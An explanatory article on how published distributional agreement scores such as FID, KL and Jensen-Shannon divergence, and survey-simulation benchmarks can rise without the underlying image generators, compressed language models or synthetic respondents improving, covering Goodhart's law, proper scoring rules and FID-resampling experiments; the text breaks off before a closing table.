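# How vendors can improve a published benchmark score without improving the product

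## What is a distributional agreement score, and who gains from a good one?

A distributional agreement score measures how closely the overall pattern of a system's outputs matches a reference pattern, called the reference distribution. It might compare generated images with photographs, or simulated survey answers with those of real people. It does not grade outputs individually. If 40% of the public answers yes to a question, a simulated public scores well when about 40% of its members also answer yes, regardless of which ones.

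Scores of this kind are proxy metrics, which stand in for a quality that is harder to measure. Developers use them because asking people to judge thousands of images is slow and expensive. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of image generators, describes automatic measures as often indispensable where large human studies are impractical. But the vendor, meaning whoever builds or sells the system and benefits from a good score, often also computes the score and decides how to compute it. A vendor can be a large laboratory or a hobbyist who uploads models.

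### Three products and their references

An image generator turns a written description, or random noise, into a picture. Buyers want pictures that look right and show what they asked for. The usual score for these generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID and used it to compare 50,000 generated images with the training set, the same real images the generator had learned from. Developers normally compute FID themselves and publish it in the paper that presents the new model. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) observes that FID steers the choice of architecture and settings, and that researchers accept a faster way of generating images once it matches or lowers the old FID.

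At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Quantization compresses a large model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which produces a copy that takes less memory but has slightly different probabilities. The reference distribution is the original model's probabilities on some test text. The buyer, who often downloads the file for free, wants a model that fits on an ordinary machine and still answers like the original. The person who made the copy often computes the agreement score too, on a text they choose.

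Synthetic respondents are language models that answer survey questions as members of some population would. The reference distribution is the percentage of real people who gave each answer. SynthBench's *Methodology* sets out a public scoring scheme that a group named DataViking-Tech released in 2026. The scheme takes human answers from sources such as the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a large US survey. Its headline score averages five parts: the match in percentages, the ranking of the options, the response to demographic instructions, evenness across groups and the rate of refusals. Submitters run the models and send in the results, and the maintainers publish the scores. A plain language model with no demographic instructions gets about 0.58 out of 1, and the maintainers write that every dedicated product must beat this "to justify its existence". Sellers of synthetic respondents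 therefore have an interest in raising their scores by even a few hundredths. Buyers, though, want to forecast answers to questions that nobody has yet put to real people, and no one can compute a score for those questions.

In two of these markets, the buyer can't easily check the score. Someone who needs the compressed model usually lacks the hardware to run the original for comparison, and someone who needs simulated answers doesn't have the human ones. An image buyer can look at pictures, but a few dozen reveal little about a distribution.

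### Four measures of disagreement

Write *P* for the reference distribution and *Q* for the system's own, so that *P(x)* and *Q(x)* are the probabilities of an outcome *x*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it is asymmetric, so swapping *P* and *Q* usually changes the result. It ignores how similar the outcomes are to each other. If "sofa" and "Tuesday" were equally likely to begin with, shifting a given amount of probability from "couch" to either one changes the result equally.

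KL divergence suits compressed language models because the original and compressed models both assign a probability to every token at every position in the test text. The scorer can therefore compute the sum exactly at each position and average the results. It works less well for surveys because the divergence is infinite whenever *Q* gives zero probability to an answer that *P* allows, which happens easily when answers are sampled. By default, SynthBench draws 30 answers for each question and persona. If 2% of real people choose an option, even a perfect simulation has about a 55% chance of never drawing it, which makes its KL divergence from the human answers infinite.

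The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) gets round this by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

$$JSD(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and, as *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) points out, always defined, but it too ignores how far apart the outcomes lie. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives an example with two parallel line segments, where the JSD jumps to log 2 as soon as there is any gap between them and stays there however wide the gap becomes.

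A reported JSD of 0.2 is incomplete without the definition and the logarithm base used. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the maximum as 2 log 2, which results from leaving the two factors of one half out of the definition. SynthBench scores the match in percentages as one minus the average JSD, so the worst possible panel would get 0 on that part with base-2 logarithms and 0.31 with natural logarithms.

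Total variation is the simplest of the four:

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It does not depend on how far the probability would have to move. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. Their total variation is 1 whenever the points differ, however close together they are.

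Suppose 50% of real people agree with a survey statement, 30% are neutral and 20% disagree. Panel A returns 60%, 30% and 10%, and panel B returns 50%, 40% and 10%. Both panels halve the share who disagree, but panel B's error is milder because it moves those people to neutral, while panel A moves them to agreement.

| Measure (natural logarithms) | Panel A: 60/30/10 | Panel B: 50/40/10 |
|---|---|---|
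| KL divergence from the human answers | 0.047 | 0.052 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Total variation is the same for both panels, and the other measures give the milder mistake a slightly worse score. One minus the JSD is about 0.99 for both. Readers who see 0.99 out of 1 will probably not guess that half of the dissenters are missing.

None of this carries over directly to images. A survey question has a handful of possible answers, but no two photographs are alike, and a generated image will practically never coincide with a real one. Heusel and colleagues therefore compared images in a feature space, the numerical description that a trained network gives of each image. They passed every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and kept the 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. They then calculated the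 mean *μ* of those numbers over all the images and their covariance *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The Fréchet distance compares the two summaries, with *r* for real and *g* for generated:

$$d^2=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. FID is the squared distance the formula gives for Inception features.

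Unlike the other three measures, the Fréchet distance reflects how far apart things lie, at least in feature space. But it depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets of features. Suppose a feature equals −1 for half the images and +1 for the other half. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so its Fréchet distance from a smooth bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation is zero, although the two distributions look nothing alike. Heusel and colleagues knew that they were losing information, but they kept only the mean and covariance "for practical reasons" and assumed that the features follow a bell curve, which those two summaries describe completely.

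### Goodhart's law

People who worry about numbers like these usually cite Goodhart's law, which comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England from 1968, tells the story in his career memoir, *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997). Around 1970 he and his colleagues found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on lending, because if the relation held, it could steer the money supply with interest rates alone. It lifted the limits in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, but it continued to hold for a narrower measure. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries the relation that failed worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's chosen indicator.

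Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. He wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" after "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker, Parsons and Azevedo trace it to page 308 of her article *'Improving ratings'* (1997) in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open research. Her article was about auditing British universities, and the sentence referred to examination results. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written a chapter on the history of accountability a year earlier.

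Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it makes a stronger claim. Goodhart described a tendency in one kind of statistical relation, while Strathern's wording rules out targets that remain fairly good measures, and plenty do. Her sentence also leaves out that nobody in Goodhart's account needed to cheat. Once the limits had gone, banks competed for deposits by offering higher interest, and some borrowers could then profit by putting a loan straight back into a bank. This increased broad money, but the people responsible were thinking about profit and market share, not about the Bank's statistics. Critics blamed lax policy for the surge, while Goodhart put much of it down to the new competition, and the money figures fitted either explanation.

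### Improvement, deliberate gaming and accidental distortion

A published score can improve whether or not the product does. Scores are meant to track real improvement, and FID was a sensible choice for this because Heusel and colleagues showed that it rises steadily as images become noisier, blurrier or more covered in black rectangles. A developer who fixes faults like those will lower the FID by improving the product.

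Gaming a score means raising it without improving the quality it stands for, whether intentionally or not. SynthBench's maintainers describe a crude, deliberate form. The human percentages for most of their questions are public, so someone could copy them into a results file without running a model. Selective disclosure is less blatant: a vendor measures many versions, or measures one version in many ways, and publishes the most flattering result.

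Accidental distortion can produce the same figures. The same maintainers expect that future language models may train on SynthBench itself. Such a model could repeat percentages from its training data, and its developer might never know. Ordinary research habits have a similar but weaker effect. Heusel and colleagues used FID to help choose their training settings and decide when to stop training, then reported the FID they had reached. They disclosed this and treated both methods the same way, so the comparison was fair. Still, choosing the lowest point on a fluctuating curve selects partly for luck as well as quality. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise distinguish failures that need only selection on an imperfect measure from those that need another party with its own aims.

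Suppose an uploader announces that a compressed model's average KL divergence from the original is 0.03, down from 0.05 for last month's version. The same score could come from a better way of deciding which weights need the most bits, or from calibration data (sample text that guides the compression) that the uploader deliberately took from the test text. The calibration data could also have come from a large public collection that contained the test text without the uploader's knowledge.

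A score depends on the outputs, the reference and the method used to compare them, but the published figure gives only the result, however many decimal places it has. Seemingly minor details of the method can matter. For example, *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites findings that conclusions based on FID depend substantially on the number of images. A low FID also doesn't guarantee the quality the buyer had in mind, since, as Lee and Kim argue, the same low value is equally consistent with individual images having become worse. The outputs don't show the vendor's intent either, so a buyer could learn it only from the vendor's records or an honest account from the vendor.

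A second measurement can resolve some of the ambiguity. SynthBench keeps the human answers to 20% of its questions private and flags any submission whose public and private scores differ by more than 0.05. This should expose a copied file, and perhaps also a model that had memorised the public answers, but it can't show whether the developer cheated or the model memorised the answers by accident. Buyers may not care which it was, because a panel that has memorised the test is no better at new questions if it did so by accident. The difference does matter for preventing the problem, since a penalty for cheating won't stop a leak that the vendor never noticed.

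## Why can the score improve when the product does not?

Leaked test answers are the most obvious way for a score to rise while the product stays the same. A vendor can also change the product in ways the scoring formula doesn't account for, or leave the product alone and choose a formula that gives it a higher score. Simple arithmetic shows how each of these works.

### Differences that leave the score unchanged

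A fair coin flip, counted as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard normal variable (a bell curve). The Fréchet distance used here is calculated only from means and variances, so the distance between the two is 0, a perfect score, as it was for the two-valued image feature in the previous section.

The choice of measure determines whether the coin and the bell curve count as identical, moderately different or completely different. Their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the coin puts all its probability on two points where the bell curve has none. The squared Wasserstein distance gives the intermediate result. It can be estimated by drawing two large samples of equal size, sorting each from lowest to highest and pairing them in order. The negative draws from the bell curve pair with the −1s and the positive draws with the +1s, and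 the average squared gap is 2 − 2√(2/π), or about 0.40.

The coin is the simplest case of a result that *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves. If the features of the real images vary in *r* independent directions, 2*r* suitably weighted points are enough to reproduce their mean and covariance exactly, which makes the FID zero. With one feature, mean 0 and variance 1, the two points are +1 and −1. For the 2,048 Inception features, 4,096 points are enough. The researchers then took 4,096 copies of a single picture and adjusted the pixels to move the features towards the target points. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, although the changes were too slight for anyone to see.

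Survey scores can also miss how answers to different questions are related. Suppose half of all people say yes to each of two questions, and everyone gives the same answer to both. A simulator that picks each answer by a separate coin toss returns 50% yes for both questions, so it gets full marks on any measure that scores each question separately. But it also reports that a quarter of the population says yes to the first question and no to the second, when nobody does.

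*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small open models with human populations on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, treating each conversation as one respondent. It measured how closely the models matched both people's individual answers and the correlations between those answers. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering came closest to Americans on individual questions, but its correlations were 1.62 from the American pattern, while the human populations in the comparison differ from each other by only 0.64 to 0.95. A LLaMA model in the same setup matched the individual answers much less well but the correlations somewhat better, at 1.29.

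### The choice of measure

Suppose people's answers to a five-point question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and a simulator returns 2%, 13%, 70%, 13% and 2%. The share of answers expressing strong views is 20% among people but only 4% in the simulator's results. For comparison, the last column of the table shows results for a random-number generator that picks each option 20% of the time.

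| Measure | Simulator | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the human mean | 0 | 0 |
| One minus Jensen-Shannon divergence (natural logarithms) | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| One minus Jensen-Shannon divergence (base 2) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| One minus total variation | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Variance (humans: 1.20) | 0.42 | 2.00 |

A vendor can truthfully advertise a perfect match on the average, 94% agreement, or 70% agreement. But the last column shows that random answers do at least as well in each case.

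Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build that comparison into the score. Their benchmark of 20 datasets reports how much of the distance between uniform guessing and the human answers a model closes: 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

where *U* is the uniform distribution. The simulator's total variation from the human answers is 0.30 and the uniform guess's is 0.20, so the simulator gets −50. (For real models, Hu and colleagues divide by the average over a whole dataset, because the simple version breaks down when people themselves split evenly.) The best of their 45 models scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero.

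The bunching in the example is realistic. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which synthetic samples matched human averages but varied too little. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), telling language models to simulate humans cut the typical variance of their answers by about 61% across 1,310 questionnaire items. That drop is relative to the same models under a neutral prompt, not to real people, but it is close to the 65% in the example. The example's divergence is also realistic. With either logarithm, it falls within the range of 0.056 to 0.090 that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports for Jensen-Shannon divergence on a large US survey when models gave single answers.

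Published comparisons of models can change with the measure used. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) simulated surveys of cybersecurity staff. The models looked close to the humans when scored by one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A chi-square score, which heavily penalises errors on rarely chosen options, showed large mismatches for most of the models and ranked them very differently. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found something similar for the number of items shoppers buy. The models did well on means, but on the full distribution every one of them did worse than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

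A score can improve without the product improving even when the vendor isn't being devious. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) points out that the choice of distance measure can be arbitrary, and that without a baseline nobody can easily tell whether a given value is large. Whoever chooses the measure usually knows which one makes the product look better.

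Settings outside the formula matter as much. Libovický's Mistral model had a mean squared difference of 0.188 from American answers when it always took the most likely next word, and 0.022 when it drew words at random according to their probabilities. By comparison, the gap between Germany and Iran is only 0.069. The lower figure is an improvement only if the vendor ships the random setting, because otherwise the published score was measured with a setting that customers don't get.

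### Copying a public reference

A stricter measure does not protect a benchmark against copying. A thousand five-point questions have 5,000 published percentages, which fit in a small spreadsheet. A "simulator" that looks up its answers in that spreadsheet matches the human results exactly on means, variance, total variation and every divergence. Similarly, an image generator that returns its own training photographs has an FID of zero against them without producing any new images.

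A vendor can also copy some answers and let the product produce the rest. If a simulator really scores 0.70 and the vendor looks up half the answers, the average becomes 0.85, which could pass for the score of a good product. Schools had this problem earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing answers from a statewide test to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

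### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians have a theory of how to reward honest reporting, which developed largely around weather forecasting. A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the probabilities she states and what then happens. The rule is strictly proper if she can expect her best score only by stating the probabilities she believes, so "honesty is the best policy" (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to 1952.

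The standard example is the log score. The forecaster reports probabilities *q*, outcome *x* occurs, and she receives log *q(x)*. If the true probabilities are *p*, her expected score is the sum of *p(x)* log *q(x)*. By reporting *q* instead of *p* she gives up

$$\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

This loss is never negative. For any positive number *t*, the natural logarithm of *t* is at most *t* − 1, with equality only at *t* = 1. Setting *t* = *q(x)*/*p(x)*, multiplying by *p(x)* and adding up gives

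$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\le\sum_x q(x)-\sum_x p(x)=0$$

So the forecaster's expected score is lower than it could be unless *q* equals *p* everywhere. This loss is the KL divergence, the usual score for compressed language models. In the five-point example, someone predicting the next person's answer expects a score of −1.47 if she reports the true shares and −1.74 if she reports the simulator's. The difference of 0.27 is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares.

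A rule can look sensible but fail this test. Suppose the forecaster's score is *q(x)*, the probability she gave to the answer that came up. Reporting the true shares earns her 0.26 on average, the simulator's shares earn 0.34, and putting everything on the middle option earns 0.40, so the rule rewards her for giving minority answers no probability. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Rescaling a proper score can also make it improper. Weather services often express a score relative to a reference forecast, so that they can compare places where the weather is easy to predict with places where it is hard, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the result is generally improper.

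The proof assumes that the forecaster doesn't know the outcome. If she has seen the next respondent's answer, she can give it a probability of 1 and score log 1 = 0, the maximum. A vendor who copies published percentages gets a KL divergence of zero for the same reason. The rule still works as designed, since it rewards accuracy, but it gives a copied report the same score as an equally accurate forecast.

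The other weakness is that a proper rule assesses only the quantity it scores. The simulator that tosses a separate coin for each question reports the right shares on both, so it does as well as possible on each question's log score. Only a score on pairs of answers would penalise it. Gneiting and Raftery describe another case, from a 2005 forecasting contest. Some targets took only certain fixed values, but the log score was applied to continuous probability densities, so entrants could raise their scores by placing tall spikes on those values. Putting 10% of the probability into a strip 0.001 wide gives a density of 100 there, which scores 4.6 whenever that value comes up. A standard bell curve never scores more than −0.92. Narrowing the strip raises the score without limit but adds no information about the world.

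### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart under pressure into four kinds, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when random error in a score influences which version is selected. In the simplest model, the metric equals the goal plus a random error. If quality and error vary equally and independently, a version that scores two points above average owes, on average, one point to quality and one to error. An uploader who compresses a model in several ways, measures each copy on a short text and releases the best-scoring one will publish an inflated score even without any bad intent. A longer text would shrink the error, but the effect can't be avoided with an inexact measure.

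In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant compare it to a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for. Removing blur and noise lowers FID, but once the means and covariances nearly match, they give the developer little further information, and the remaining faults may be ones the formula doesn't measure.

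Causal Goodhart happens when someone sets the metric directly and cuts its link to the goal. Suppose the vendor of the five-point simulator replaces half of the simulated people with random answers. The shares become 11%, 16.5%, 45%, 16.5% and 11%. One minus total variation rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and the variance rises from 0.42 to 1.21, almost exactly the human 1.20. Real opinions vary because people differ, but these random answers have nothing to do with age, income or anything else the buyer might want to break them down by. On a question where nearly everyone agrees, the same change would show a large opposition that doesn't exist. The vendor might well have made it in good faith, after noticing that the simulator's answers were too uniform.

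The adversarial kind involves a second party with aims of its own. For example, a marketplace ranks survey simulators by score to put good ones near the top, and a vendor who wants sales copies the public answers. Manheim and Garrabrant also use the cobra bounty story, which they treat as possibly a legend. In the story, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Better statistics would not have helped the authorities much, because the breeders were responding to the payment and would have done the same if the authorities had required different proof of a dead cobra.

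### Effort and the unmeasured task

A vendor may also raise its score without doing anything underhand, by shifting effort to what the benchmark measures and neglecting the rest. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed this problem in employment contracts. In their analysis, an employer cares about two tasks but can measure only one. The worker has limited attention, and an hour on either task takes the same effort. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured task, the worker loses some of that bonus with every hour spent on the other, and so moves to the measured task. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores likewise argued that teaching basic skills would crowd out curiosity and writing.

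Their first proposition goes further than the critics' complaint. In it, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not the contractor's care or helpfulness. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract includes no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This works because the contractor will put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how to divide it between punctuality and care.

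Suppose a development team will work ten weeks for its salary, and the product's value is the square root of (weeks on the score × weeks on everything else). If the team spends five weeks on each, the value is 5. If the vendor offers a bonus for the score, the team might work twelve weeks and spend them all on the score, which would make the value 0. These invented numbers are extreme, because few products become worthless when developers neglect one side of them, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the product becoming worthless.

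The result doesn't apply directly because a buyer can't put a vendor on a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent is probably to give the published score less weight when the benchmark leaves out much of what matters.

Strong rewards can also be optimal in the same model. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus goes up if work on the measured task makes the other task easier. For example, cleaning a training set to lower an image generator's FID might also make the generator follow instructions better. Finding out whether vendors' tasks compete or help each other requires data, because the theory does not determine it.

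### When chasing the score improves the product

A score can still be useful after vendors start to care about it. In the noise model above, half of the winner's lead was luck and half was real. More generally, if quality and score follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, products that score two standard deviations above the mean are, on average, 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in quality. With a correlation of 0.3, they are only 0.6 above, which is still better than choosing at random. The risk for buyers is that vendors' efforts to raise the score will lower the correlation, as they do in the causal and adversarial cases.

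A measure can remain useful even when people deliberately manipulate it. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy) models borrowers who can inflate a figure that lenders use to predict repayment. A lender who re-estimates the prediction on inflated data has to discount the figure, but it keeps some predictive value. In one version of the model, every borrower inflates the figure by the same amount, so the lender can subtract that amount and predict as well as if nobody had cheated. By analogy, if every vendor's score were 0.05 too high, the ranking would not change, but uneven inflation does harm because it favours the least scrupulous vendors.

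Some AI research also supports the use of benchmarks. Hu and colleagues credit large benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with contributing significantly to better models, though they assume this rather than test it. Berthet and colleagues tracked an image generator through ordinary training and found that FID and their own alternative measure, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), moved closely together. Such training doesn't aim at FID directly, so the result shows that FID follows normal progress but doesn't show that it would remain reliable if someone deliberately tried to improve the score.

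To tell the cases apart, a buyer needs evidence that the vendor wasn't optimising for the score. The easiest evidence to get is a second metric. MIND compares sorted feature values along many random directions, so matching the mean and covariance isn't enough to bring it to zero. When Berthet and colleagues altered the 4,096 copies of one picture, MIND fell to 31.1% of its starting value while FID fell to 11.2%. The gap is a warning sign, but a buyer who saw both scores improve could easily have taken MIND's drop of more than two thirds as confirmation. Both metrics use Inception features, so they miss some of the same problems. A useful second metric has to measure something the first one doesn't. For the panel with half its answers replaced at random, it could measure correlations between answers, since variance wouldn't help.

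People can catch problems that the score does not reflect. Anyone who scrolled through those 4,096 images would have noticed the trick in seconds. But people are poor at estimating how often something occurs across thousands of pictures, and they would probably be delighted with a generator that returns its training photographs.

Performance in use comes closest to what the buyer is paying for. A survey buyer can put a few of the same questions to real people after the vendor has delivered the simulated answers, so the vendor can't have copied the real ones. This is slow, and it means paying for some of the fieldwork that the product was supposed to replace. The test also has to match the buyer's own use. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models that gave a whole distribution had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of only 0.011 to 0.023 from the human answers, yet even the best model was worse than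 simple statistical baselines at predicting what a particular person would say. Such models might satisfy a pollster, but they would not satisfy a company that wants to know which customers to call.

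## How far can an image generator's score be improved without better images?

Researchers can answer this question unusually directly by lowering an image generator's FID on purpose and then looking at the pictures. The simplest method is to change which images go into the calculation without changing the generator. Since April 2026, developers have also had a practical way to train a generator on FID itself.

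### Which parts of a picture affect FID

FID's 2,048 features start out as 2,048 small maps that Inception makes of each picture. Each map is an 8-by-8 grid that records how strongly one visual pattern shows up in each part of the picture. The scorer averages each grid into a single number, which discards much of the information about where things are, and only these averages reach the Fréchet formula. (Besides the number of images, the resizing method also affects the result.)

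These features are one layer away from Inception's final output, a score for each of the roughly 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects FID for generated human faces. ImageNet has categories for seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards, but none for people or faces. The researchers added one image to the statistics of 49,999 generated faces and calculated which regions of that image most influenced FID. Those regions were mostly outside the face and tended to cover the object named by Inception's top category. For generated cats, the influential regions were more often on the cat, because ImageNet has several cat categories, though a washbasin in the background could still influence FID.

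So the developer of a face generator can lower its FID by getting the proportion of bow ties right. Misshapen eyes might matter less.

### Selecting from the generator's own images

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then measured how much FID would fall if they matched these incidental objects and changed nothing else. They first did this roughly, by counting how many real faces fell into each of Inception's top categories and picking generated faces to match those counts. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

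For the full version, the researchers generated 250,000 faces with the StyleGAN2 generator and gave each image a weight. They adjusted the weights step by step to minimize the weighted collection's FID, then drew 50,000 images at random, with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell to 1.78, although the generator hadn't changed and could have produced all the same images without the weighting.

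Suppose, for example, that 5% of real portraits include a seat belt but only 3% of generated ones do. A set of 250,000 generated portraits would then have 7,500 with seat belts, and a sample of 50,000 needs only 2,500 to match the real share. Someone who can choose which portraits go into the sample can therefore match that share exactly without improving any image. The weights do the same for all 2,048 features at once, as far as the available images allow.

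To check whether the pictures had improved in some other way, the researchers recomputed the Fréchet distance with features from three other networks. The distances aren't comparable between networks, but the percentage falls are informative.

| Feature network | What it learned to do | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Sort images into ImageNet categories | 5.30 | 1.78 | 66.4% |
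| ResNet-50 | Sort images into ImageNet categories | 6.11 | 3.85 | 37.0% |
| SwAV | Group images without category labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | 12.7% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | 4.3% |

The improvement is smaller when the network is less closely tied to ImageNet's categories. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared random images from the tenth with the largest weights and the tenth with the smallest. They found realistic and visibly flawed faces in roughly equal proportions in both, which suggests that the weighting did not favor better images. They remark that a real improvement of 60% would be a major breakthrough and obvious to anyone who looked at the images.

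One could defend the lower score, because FID measures how closely two distributions agree, and a collection with the right share of seat belts does agree better with the real one. The improvement in CLIP features was also larger for some subjects, at 11.1% for places and 10.7% for cats. But a buyer of a face generator cares about the faces, and in any case would get the selected images only if the vendor also shipped the selection procedure.

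### A good score by accident

The same weakness can affect a comparison even when nobody selects anything. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator that makes images against a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Projected FastGAN is another GAN, whose discriminator uses features from a network that had already learned ImageNet's categories. Developers liked this design because it trained faster and produced much lower FIDs.

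Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a Projected FastGAN on faces and compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had almost the same FID (5.28 and 5.30, respectively). The two also scored almost the same on how much of the variety in real faces they covered (0.45 and 0.46). But the Projected FastGAN faces had many more distortions, and their distance from real faces, measured in CLIP features, was 4.67, compared with 2.76 for StyleGAN2. A preference study by Projected FastGAN's own designers had also found its faces worse and less varied than StyleGAN2's, despite large gains in FID.

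The likely explanation is that the discriminator was sensitive to ImageNet's categories and so led the generator to reproduce them. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe this happened, but they didn't isolate the effect by, for instance, training the same GAN with a discriminator that had never learned those categories. The explanation fits the resampling results well, and it doesn't require bad faith from the developers, who had a good engineering reason for their choice of discriminator.

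The same researchers still trust FID for some uses. Very high values reliably indicate that training has failed. The score also works well for following one training run, and when a developer varies a few settings of one design, lower values generally go with better pictures. The researchers base this last point on conversations with people who have trained more than 10,000 generators, not on a controlled test. FID is less reliable for comparing different designs, which is the purpose of a published ranking.

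### Training a generator on its own score

Developers had long used FID to choose between designs and settings, but it needs so many images that training on it directly was hard. At each training step, a generator makes a batch of perhaps 1,024 images, and the training program adjusts the generator to reduce a measured error, called the loss. A batch that size is too small to describe a distribution over 2,048 features, because its covariance shows no variation in at least half of the possible directions, however varied the generator's output is. A batch of 50,000 would be big enough, but few developers had the computing power to calculate the adjustment from that many images at every step.

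Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, got round this by using different sets of images for the two jobs. They estimate the means and covariances from a large pool of recent images, but calculate the adjustments from the current batch alone and treat the rest of the pool as fixed. One version of their method, FD-loss, keeps the features of the most recent images in a queue. The other stores only running averages. After each batch the mean becomes

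$$\mu_t=\beta\,\mu_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}$$

with *β* set to 0.999, so that the newest batch supplies 0.1% of the estimate. The program keeps a similar running average of the products of pairs of features, and the covariance follows from the two.

The score depends heavily on the size of the pool. pMF-B, a small generator that makes an image in a single pass, started with an FID of 3.31. Training on one batch at a time worsened it to 3.84. A queue of 50,000 images lowered it to 0.89, and the running averages lowered it to 0.81. With a queue of 500,000, many of the stored features came from outdated versions of the generator, and FID fell only to 1.22.

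The method needs no real images during this training, only the means and covariances of the ImageNet training set. The published FID uses the same statistics, so the generator is trained on the statistics used to score it. Yang and colleagues are open about this, since part of their aim was to find out what would happen.

The best generators trained this way reached an FID of 0.72, while 50,000 real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set, scored 1.68. Taken literally, this means the generated images resemble ImageNet photographs more closely than other ImageNet photographs do. Several generators had scored better than the real photographs even before anyone trained them this way, including BAR-L with an FID of 1.01. Below 1.68, then, a lower FID can hardly mean that the images are more realistic.

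To get a second opinion, Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces and divided each result by what the validation photographs score there:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{FD(\text{generated},\ \text{training set})}{FD(\text{validation photographs},\ \text{training set})}$$

Their headline measure is the average of the six ratios, so real photographs score exactly 1. The ratios come from Inception, CLIP and SigLIP2 (both trained to match images with text), MAE (trained to fill in missing parts of images), DINOv2 and ConvNeXt. Because the formula gives a squared distance, a ratio of 4 means that images are twice as far from the training set as real photographs. The researchers overstate the gap by reading a ratio of 2 as "twice as far". BAR-L averages 3.57, and every generator they tested scores worse than the photographs.

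The table shows what happened to six generators after training on Inception features alone, and after training on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together.

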